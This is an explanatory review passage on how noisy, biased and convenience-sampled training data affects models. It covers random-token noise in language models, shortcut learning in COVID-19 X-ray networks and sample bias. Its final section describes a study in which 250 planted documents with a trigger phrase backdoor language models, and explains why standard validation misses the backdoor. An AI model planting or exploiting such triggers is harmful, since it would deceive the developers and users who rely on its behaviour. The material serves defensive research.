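With illustrative values of p_c = 0.05, p_n = 0.00001 and r = 10,000, the limit is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Below this limit, the best model for the mixed data is also the best model for clean text.

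This argument applies to the best possible model, not the one that training finds, and the measured loss did rise a little. But it implies that easier-to-predict noise, which has a higher p_n, should do less harm to the clean loss. Ru and colleagues tested this by replacing the evenly spread random tokens with tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, again at 5%, and the clean loss was lower.

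### Whether performance on tasks suffers more

A model trained on noisy text may be less useful than one trained on clean text, even if its loss on clean text is low. Ru and colleagues froze their models and trained small classifiers on top of them for four tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. With the simplest kind of classifier, the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2% accuracy, and the model trained with narrow noise averaged 69.8%. The narrow-noise model nevertheless had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with the same amount of evenly spread noise.

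However, the evidence for hidden damage is thin. The model with 20% evenly spread noise averaged 71.3%, slightly above the clean model. The model with narrow noise matched the clean one, at 71.1% against 71.0%, when the classifier on top was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. This suggests that the information was still in the model but was harder for a linear classifier to use.

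Ru and colleagues propose a remedy for developers who cannot retrain the underlying model. They add small random disturbances to the model's outputs while training the classifier, and penalise any resulting change in the classifier's gradient, the direction in which training would move it. This raised the average for the narrow-noise model from 69.8% to 70.7%. It also raised the average for the clean model from 71.2% to 71.9%, so the method appears to improve classifiers in general more than it corrects for noisy pretraining.

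### How the damage grows with the corruption rate

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how quickly a model's performance on clean text worsens as ε rises. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, built like the open language model OLMo. The clean data came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

The corrupted passages were formatted as chats in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. In one version the reply was text made from 256 random bytes, and in the other it was a French translation of the beginning of an English document. Halder and colleagues kept all the clean documents and inserted these passages at random between them, so ε = 0.05 meant about one corrupted token for every 19 clean ones. Each corrupted model had a clean counterpart with the same design and number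 of training tokens.

They call this poisoning, and an attacker planting a backdoor would also use a repeated marker. But they never test whether the marker triggers anything. They measure only the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = (perplexity of the corrupted model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

so the results are informative about random corruption too. The marker does make the bad passages easier to tell apart from ordinary text than most gibberish on the web would be.

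Over the range they tested, the rise approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where the exponent a was not a whole number. Neither a nor C was a constant of nature. Both drifted as training went on, and at the end of the planned training both were higher for larger models.

A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means the damage falls faster as the data get cleaner. Whether a larger model is more sensitive therefore depends on ε. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.2. At ε = 0.1, perplexity rises by 10% for the small model and 12.6% for the large one. At ε = 0.01, it rises by 1% for the small model and only 0.8% for the large one.

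### Why a smooth loss would give an exponent of 2

The fractional exponent surprised Halder and colleagues because a standard argument predicts a = 2. Consider a model with one parameter θ, for which the loss on clean text is θ² and the loss on gibberish is (θ − 1)². Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) · θ² + ε · (θ − 1)²

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε², so doubling the corruption rate would quadruple the clean loss. At a corruption rate of 1%, the parameter moves by 0.01 and the clean loss rises by only 0.0001.

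The same thing happens with millions of parameters. At the best setting for clean text, the clean loss has no slope in any direction. Adding a share ε of gibberish pulls the parameters away with a force proportional to ε. The curvature of the clean loss resists the pull, so the parameters move by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a bowl, height grows with the square of the distance, which gives

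rise in clean loss ≈ (ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the gibberish loss at the clean optimum, and H is the matrix describing the curvature of the clean loss. Halder and colleagues prove this for any losses that can be written as power series, provided the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum and the clean test loss has its minimum at the same place. Under these conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear.

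If training stops before it reaches the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope at that point, which adds a term proportional to ε. That term can produce an exponent of 1, but not a true fractional exponent.

### How heavy tails lower the exponent

The proof fails if the loss has nearly flat directions. The formula contains the inverse of the curvature, so a weak pull can move the parameters far in those directions. In the theory of Halder and colleagues, fractional exponents arise when such directions are common enough to give the inverse curvature a heavy tail.

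Insurance claims illustrate the mechanism. Suppose an insurer wants to know the average claim, but a small fraction ε of the records contain typing errors. To limit their influence, the insurer counts every claim above a cap τ as exactly τ. A low cap removes part of the large, genuine claims for floods, while a high cap gives the typing errors more weight. Suppose the first effect contributes an error of 1/τ and the second an error of ετ, in suitable units. Their sum is smallest at τ = 1/√ε, where it equals 2√ε. If the loss is the square of this error, it is 4ε, so the exponent of ε is 1 instead of 2.

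In general, if the first error shrinks as τ^(−β) and the second grows as ε · τ^γ, the two are of equal size when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The squared error then has the exponent

a = 2β / (β + γ)

This is close to 2 if β is large, because the cap then removes very little from the clean data. With heavy tails, β is small, and a can take any value below 2.

Nobody caps the data in language-model training, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has the same effect. Training progresses quickly in directions where the loss is steeply curved and slowly where it is nearly flat. After a time T, it has made little progress in directions with curvature much below 1/T. Longer training picks up more of the clean signal in the flat directions, but also gives the corrupted passages more time to move the parameters in those directions.

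They measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. The share of directions with an inverse curvature above τ fell roughly as τ^(−0.3), which is a very heavy tail. With their simplest assumptions about how the clean signal and the corruption spread over these directions, the exponent is

a = 2 − 2/(2 + 0.3) ≈ 1.13

This value comes from the theory and the curvature measurement, not from a fit to the perplexity curves. The table applies it to a hypothetical model whose perplexity rises by 2% at a corruption rate of 1%.

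| Corruption rate ε | Rise in perplexity if a = 1 | If a = 1.13 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 4% | 4.4% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 12.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 27% | 200% |

Reading the table from the bottom up also shows how much a developer would gain by filtering. Halving the amount of gibberish removes three quarters of the damage if the exponent is 2, but only a little over half if it is 1.13.

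The earlier GPT-2 results allow a rough check. Quadrupling ε, the share of random tokens, from 5% to 20% multiplied the rise in loss by about five, from 0.2% to 1%. This corresponds to an exponent of log 5 / log 4, or 1.16. Because both loss figures are rounded, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5, but it is unlikely to be 2.

An exponent between 1 and 2 does not prove the heavy-tail theory. For a fixed length of training, the theory's formula is the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term proportional to ε², which looks much like a fractional power over a limited range of corruption rates. A true fractional law appears only if the training time grows in a particular way as ε shrinks, and Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were near the right length. They present the link to language models as a plausible mechanism and say that experiments have not yet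 confirmed several of its assumptions.

The law may also fail when the corruption rate ε is very small. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found two exponents, one for ample data per parameter and one for scarce data. If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, the bad ones only shift the average slightly. If a parameter has only a few clean examples, a single bad one can move it a long way, and ε then determines how many parameters this happens to. For one moderately heavy tail, the exponent is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data, so reducing ε 100-fold would reduce the damage 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second.

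### When noise makes training fail

The noise described so far has only made models slightly worse. Sometimes, though, the loss rises sharply during training and never recovers, which developers call divergence. A divergent run can waste a lot of computing time, and developers have long suspected bad data as a cause. Ru and colleagues saw no divergence even at 20% noise, but Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) produced many divergent runs in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*.

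Researchers inserted random tokens into clean documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on the result. They repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds, because runs that differ only in the seed can behave differently. For example, two of four such runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise diverged. A run counted as divergent if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

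Noise did more harm when it contained fewer different tokens. Real gibberish often uses few symbols, such as the digits and lowercase letters in a hash code. With 55% noise, a 540-million-parameter model became much more likely to diverge as the researchers narrowed the noise from the full vocabulary of 200,000 tokens to five. The choice of those five made almost no difference, even though some sets were extremely common in the clean text and others never occurred in it. Inserting noise between the clean tokens caused more failures than overwriting clean tokens with it.

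Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Ru and colleagues' to the type of noise, since the earlier models were trained on random tokens from the whole vocabulary. The placement of the noise probably also contributes. Ru and colleagues' explanation applies only when clean text and gibberish have different opening passages. When random tokens sit in the middle of a document, the model has to predict clean words from a mixture of clean and random text.

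Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. Making a 10-layer model wider, from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters, had a limited effect. At a fixed width, going from 5 to 35 layers made training far less stable. The deepest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with only 5% noise, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few runs. The models lacked a common stabilising technique that normalises part of the attention calculation, so models that use it may tolerate more noise.

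Too high a learning rate, which makes training steps too large, can also cause divergence. The remedy is different, so a developer needs to know which problem caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues found that attention scores, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, differed between the two kinds of failure. After 1,000 steps, the largest score was above about 4,000 in runs that later diverged because of the learning rate, but the threshold was only about 1,800 in runs that diverged because of noise. If a run fails with a largest score between the two, noisy data is the more likely cause.

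### Preparing a model with synthetic sequences

Filters leave some noise behind, so Guo and colleagues tried to make the model less sensitive to it. Their method, synthetic pre-pre-training, adds a short stage before the model sees any human text. They use 1,000 small recurrent networks with random parameters to generate sequences of tokens. Each network produces one token at a time from a running internal state. The output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones through a fixed rule. The language model trains on these sequences for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining.

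For a model with one billion parameters, this preparatory stage used 65 million tokens. When 15% of the later training sequences consisted of random tokens, the prepared model needed 49% fewer pretraining tokens to reach the final loss of an unprepared one. Starting with sequences of independent random tokens gave almost no benefit, while sequences of balanced brackets, which have a simple structure, helped a little. The model therefore seems to benefit from learning to look for structure, not just from a longer warm-up.

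Guo and colleagues examined the attention scores for an explanation. Models without the extra stage learned to use earlier random tokens to predict later ones, although the tokens had no pattern to learn. Models that had gone through the stage gradually stopped doing this during noisy pretraining.

Much of the method's benefit may have little to do with noise. At one billion parameters, it lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 at every noise level tested, several times the roughly 0.03 by which 20% random tokens raised GPT-2's loss. The comparison is loose because the models and training lengths differ, but it suggests that the extra stage mostly gives the model a better start. Some of the gain does appear to come from protection against noise, since it grew with the amount of noise in the smaller models and was larger on the noisier part of a real web collection than on the cleaner part.

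### Text that is readable but false

Unreliable sources also contain false statements that are not gibberish, such as a shop's outdated opening hours. None of the results above shows that a model can tolerate 20% false statements.

The explanation for why gibberish does little harm does not apply to false sentences. A false sentence begins the same way as a true one, so the two compete for the same prediction, as right and wrong labels do. A model can still learn that the capital of Australia is Canberra if some pages name Sydney, as long as more pages name Canberra. But a shop's opening hours may appear on only one page, and if that page is wrong, the model has no correct version to learn from.

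Average loss would also be a poor warning sign. One wrong fact changes the prediction of a few tokens among billions, so a model could learn thousands of wrong facts with little change in its perplexity on clean text. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which low-quality data reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. A developer has to test the model on the facts directly to find that kind of damage.

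## Convenience sampling: the chest X-ray collections of the COVID-19 pandemic

A well-documented case of convenience sampling dates from 2020, when researchers rushed to train networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Such networks might have helped hospitals that were short of laboratory tests.

### How researchers assembled the images

COVID-19 was new and X-rays of patients who had it were scarce, so researchers pooled public collections. Positive images often came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of X-rays copied from websites and from the figures of scientific papers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set of this kind. It had 408 images from GitHub-COVID, 312 of them positive, and 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14, an older collection from one American hospital.

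ChestX-ray14 appeared in 2017, before the disease existed, so it contained no positive images. In the pooled set, every positive image therefore came from one source and nearly every negative image from the other. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images or the position of the patients, predicted the label almost perfectly.

The training loss is the same whether a network gets the right label from the lungs or from the lettering on the X-ray. Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable connection to what the network is supposed to detect. This can happen even when every label is correct, so a search for mislabelled images would not reveal it. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that mixing data sets is common in COVID-19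 classification. When each class comes from its own source, the background of an image becomes associated with the label.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, an image network that several published COVID-19 detectors had used. They tested it on held-out images from the same sources and on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Then they did the reverse, training on the Spanish images and testing on the pooled ones. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DeGrave and colleagues obtained these averages:

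| Training images | AUC, same sources | AUC, the other set |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID and ChestX-ray14 | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two collections from the Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's advantage over random guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26, when the images came from a different source.

DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish set to offer fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods. The X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones. Hospitals often use this view for very ill patients. A rule that ignored the lungs and called every front-to-back image positive and every other image negative would have an AUC of (0.58 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.77.

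DeGrave and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside images, so the size of the network did not explain it. A large gap also remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They ran this second test because X-rays in scientific papers might show unusually clear signs of disease, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify.

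An independent study, *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, found the same pattern. When its networks classified new images from the data set they had trained on, 94% to 100% of those they flagged as COVID-19 were COVID-19 cases. On other data sets, the figure was between 10% and 61%.

### Which shortcuts the networks used

To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the small letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side.

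DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to check whether these features changed the predictions. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive one. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Moving random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Single examples like these show that the network could use the features, but not how often it did.

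The networks could also learn something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second type of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. This network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the side markers and the edges of the image.

A good result at another hospital would not rule out shortcuts, because some work there too. For example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both of the sets that DeGrave and colleagues used. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals, which helps if men and women have different rates of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside images, and part of the rest may have come from such shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected real signs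 of disease.

### How widespread the problem was

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which they judged 415 relevant from the titles and abstracts. Of those, 61 passed a check of methods and documentation. They found that none of the models in these 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

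In 45 of the 61 papers, the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias. Some public collections accepted images from anyone, so nobody could confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Some studies used children as the healthy or non-COVID group, which would let a network score well by telling children from adults. Forty-seven papers tested their models only on images from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut works as well as real medical knowledge. One paper reported a test on outside data, but that data set already contained both of its training sets.

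The review does not show that all 61 models had learned shortcuts. Small samples and poor evaluation were also problems for many of them. The models probably did little direct harm to patients, because clinicians mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. DeGrave said in a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

### Whether medical networks still have these shortcuts

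A network can learn the source of an image even if each source supplies both positive and negative images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study from before the pandemic, pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by the average rate at their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each system separately. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the systems apart. Pooling may still have helped, since the network reached 0.815 at a third hospital system, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on only one of the original two, although the uncertainty was large.

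Images in the large public X-ray collections still differ clearly depending on which collection they came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network trained to identify an image's source among four collections, including ChestX-ray14 and one of the Spanish collections above. It was almost always right, when guessing would have given 25%. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found recognisable differences between carefully curated X-ray sets, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites a similar test on 15 collections of brain scans.

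These experiments show that diagnostic networks could still use a shortcut, but not that any particular network does. That depends on how closely source and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines shortcuts in a model trained on medical images and text.

Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither difference, though they could still contain others, such as differences in how patients were positioned.

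### Networks can tell which data set a photograph came from

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether large collections of everyday photographs have a recognisable style despite their variety. They used an experiment that Torralba and Efros had introduced in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". They trained a network to identify which collection a single image came from, using a million training images from each of three collections: YFCC, with photographs from the sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, with images from the wider web.

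The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. Accuracy was lowest, at 62.8%, for a set of three in which two collections drew on the same web crawl.

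As a control, they divided one collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. When there were few images, the network memorised them and reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, because random parts of one collection have no systematic differences. The success at telling real collections apart therefore came from differences in how people had gathered them.

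The differences went beyond technical traces such as file compression. Accuracy remained at 78.1% after strong blurring, 75.1% after adding heavy noise, and 68.4% after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. The human participants mentioned clues such as white backgrounds and product pictures in DataComp, and people and scenery in YFCC, but Liu and He say it remains largely unclear which clues the networks use.

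In a related experiment, networks learned to recognise altered versions of the same image without any labels, and their loss was measured on all six collections. Loss on each collection was lowest when the network had trained on that collection. Training on an equal mixture of all six, with the total number of images held constant, gave the lowest average loss. Mixing sources is therefore a reasonable way to broaden a training set, as long as the source doesn't predict the label.

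### Why a larger sample does not remove the error

Suppose that half of a country's voters support a candidate. A website runs a poll, and 1.05% of her supporters answer it, compared with 0.95% of other voters. Overall, 1% of voters take part, and 52.5% of the respondents support her, so the poll is wrong by 2.5 percentage points, regardless of the country's size.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives an exact formula for such errors. Take a population of N people in which person i has the value Yᵢ. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and let f be the fraction of the population sampled. The sample mean is the sum of all the products RᵢYᵢ divided by fN. Subtracting the population mean leaves

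error = covariance of R and Y / f

The covariance equals the correlation ρ between R and Y, times their two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ · √((1−f)/f) · σ

In the poll, Y is 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else, so σ = 0.5. The small difference in response rates corresponds to ρ = 0.005. With f = 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025.

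A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 0.025 when n is 400. In an electorate of 230 million, the website's 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Meng reached the same figure for survey data on the 2016 US presidential election and described it as a 99.98% reduction in sample size.

With 2.3 million answers, the usual margin of error is 0.065 percentage points, so it would not reveal the actual error of 2.5 points. In an equally large random sample, the typical size of ρ would be 1/√N, or 0.00007 in this electorate. A ρ of 0.005 is 76 times as large, and if ρ stays the same as the population grows, this ratio increases with the square root of the population.

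Covering more of the population does reduce the error. At f = 0.5, the same ρ gives an error of only 0.0025. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even if the selection were somewhat biased, but that large data sets rarely cover nearly that much.

Meng asks whether a 1% survey with a 60% response rate is more trustworthy than self-reported administrative records covering 80% of the population. The square root in the identity is 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the records, so the records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. ρ cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because it depends on the values of people who are not in the sample.

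The identity also applies to training. If Y is a network's loss on each case it might be given, the sample mean is the empirical risk and the population mean is the true risk. A network that relies on side markers has a low loss on the collected X-rays and a high loss on many others, so ρ is negative and the empirical risk is too low. Minimising the empirical risk favours such networks. Averaging the losses in blocks and taking the median would not help, because every block has the same bias.

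### Importance weighting

If some groups are too common in a sample, a developer can count their examples less and those of other groups more. This is called importance weighting. Each example receives the weight

w(x) = share of cases like x in the target population / share of cases like x in the sample

and training minimises the average of w(xᵢ) · L(g_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ). A group that makes up a share q of the sample and p of the population then contributes q · (p/q) = p, as it should.

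For example, suppose a heart study recruits 900 younger people and 100 people over 65 from a population in which half the people are over 65. An irregular heartbeat affects 2% of the younger group and 20% of the older one, so the true rate is 11%, but the study finds only 38 cases among 1,000 people, or 3.8%. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the study, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for younger participants and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older ones. The 18 younger cases then count as 10 and the 20 older cases as 100, which gives the correct rate of 11%.

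This works only if the developer recorded whatever affected both selection and the outcome. If people with an irregular heartbeat felt it and were twice as likely to sign up, whatever their age, the study would find it in about 4% of younger participants and 33% of older ones. Weighting by age would then give an estimate of about 19%, well above the true 11%, and the study's data would not reveal the mistake.

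The sample must also overlap with the target population, meaning that every kind of case in the population has some chance of being sampled. If the study had recruited nobody over 65, there would be no older participants to weight. Thin overlap makes the estimate imprecise because a few people get very large weights. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted participants in the example give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were over 65, the whole sample would give about as much precision as 40.

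Weighting can also remove the correlation between source and label in a pooled set of X-rays. Suppose hospital A supplies 400 positive and 100 negative images, and hospital B supplies 100 positive and 400 negative ones. A network can get 80% of the labels right by recognising only the hospital. Weighting the images in the groups of 400 by 0.625 and those in the groups of 100 by 2.5 makes each group count as 250, so this shortcut is right for only half of the weighted total. But a large network that fits every training example has a loss near zero whatever the weights, so it may still use the shortcut.

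The pool of GitHub-COVID and ChestX-ray14 lacks the necessary overlap because ChestX-ray14 has no positive images to weight. DeGrave and colleagues note a similar limit for unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network to ignore differences between the sources. When the source almost determines the label, removing all information about the source also removes the information about the disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise researchers to have each hospital in a study collect both positive and negative images.

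## A deliberate attack for comparison: 250 planted documents

In the GPT-2 experiments above, random tokens made up as much as 20% of the training data and raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%. An attacker can cause a very different effect with far fewer random tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 documents containing random tokens to the training data of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The trained models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase and wrote ordinary text otherwise.

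Earlier work on poisoning language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, that would be 260 million tokens. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), an earlier study of classifiers, likewise named the fraction of planted samples as one of the factors that decide whether a backdoor works. But in a training set of fixed size, the fraction and the number of planted samples rise together, so an experiment has to vary the amount of clean data to separate their effects.

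### How the experiment worked

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

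The researchers chose gibberish as the planted behaviour because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model. Many behaviours that are more harmful, such as complying with requests a model should refuse, can only be measured after further training.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger phrase at the end. They compared the two sets of continuations by perplexity, which is high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that meant the text was noticeably degraded.

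### The number of documents decided the outcome

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a corruption rate of

ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

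This is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the rate was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. On average, the planted documents were about a billion tokens apart in the largest model's training data and 48 million apart in the smallest model's.

The behaviour nevertheless appeared after similar numbers of planted documents. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the study, show gibberish appearing after about 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest. The strength of the effect varied more, with 250 documents raising perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

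Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of planted samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of planted samples. Versions of Pythia saved early, halfway and late in its original training also learned the behaviour about equally fast at the same learning rate.

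In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of planted examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results implies that this increase raised the number of planted examples needed by only three or four, although they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

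Filtering half of the random gibberish out of a corpus removes roughly half of the damage or more. Filtering out half of 250 planted documents might stop the attack, since 125 is close to the number that failed. But filtering out half of 1,000 would leave 500, which was enough at every model size tested. Some defences are therefore designed to withstand a certain number of bad samples, for example by training separate models on parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

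### Why the count could matter more than the fraction

A simplified network shows how this could happen. Suppose that one weight, w, affects the output only when the trigger phrase is present. Text without the phrase then has no effect on w during training. If each planted document moves w by an amount s in the same direction, then after N planted documents

w ≈ N · s

The formula does not include the amount of clean text. If s is 0.005 and the model produces gibberish once w reaches 1, the attack needs 200 documents whether the corpus has 12 billion or 260 billion tokens.

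A parameter that affects all text instead settles at a compromise that depends on ε, as in the one-parameter example for gibberish above, so adding clean text moves it back towards the clean value. Random gibberish also has no common trigger, so its samples push many of the weights in different directions and their effects partly cancel.

Experiments on classifiers support parts of this explanation. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that updates from samples with the same trigger reinforce each other, while updates from varied clean samples partly cancel. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that classifiers learned planted samples faster than clean ones and that the planted samples' updates were more alike. It suggests this may be because all the planted samples have the same target class.

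For language models, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted samples or their fraction of the training data, but not whether the samples' effects on the weights add up in this way. They found that the model needed more planted samples in total when each batch contained more of them. This does not fit a simple sum, which would not depend on how the samples were grouped. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include planted data, but they have not tested this.

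Another possible explanation is that two effects of scale cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn from. The runs with half and twice the usual data partly test this, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The behaviour still appeared after about the same number of planted documents, so the clean text seems to have diluted them very little. However, a fourfold range is much narrower than the twentyfold range across model sizes.

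### Why ordinary validation misses the behaviour

Developers usually validate a language model by measuring its loss on held-out text and its scores on standard tests. If none of that material contains the trigger, the planted behaviour never appears. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned version of Pythia on eight standard tests, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor in the poisoned models, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would probably not have found it.

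Such an attacker also wants the model to perform normally on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists clean performance among the measures of a successful attack, because a visible drop would raise suspicion. Nobody designs random corruption to avoid suspicion, so it may well show up in validation scores, as the random wrong labels did in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment.

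The contrast between count and fraction also depends partly on what researchers measure. Halder and colleagues' power law for garbled text describes only performance on clean text. In the same model, that performance could depend on the fraction of corrupted text while a triggered behaviour depends on the number of planted documents.

### What further clean training does

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching behaviour. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five batches of planted data near the end of its original schedule, then on about 1,000 clean batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so steps 100 to 1,000 lowered it about as much as steps 10 to 100.

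In other runs, the behaviour faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had distributed the planted samples, but they compared only three distributions and drew no general rule. The simplified network above would not show this fading, because clean text would never change a weight that responds only to the trigger. In a real network, the planted behaviour probably shares weights with ordinary language.

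Training against the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model in which they had planted the behaviour during fine-tuning. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would need to know what kind of behaviour to train against.

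### Whether planted text survives crawling and curation

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. An attacker on the web would first have to get text past the crawler and the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments that outsiders leave on web pages would get past both. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages instead of posting any.

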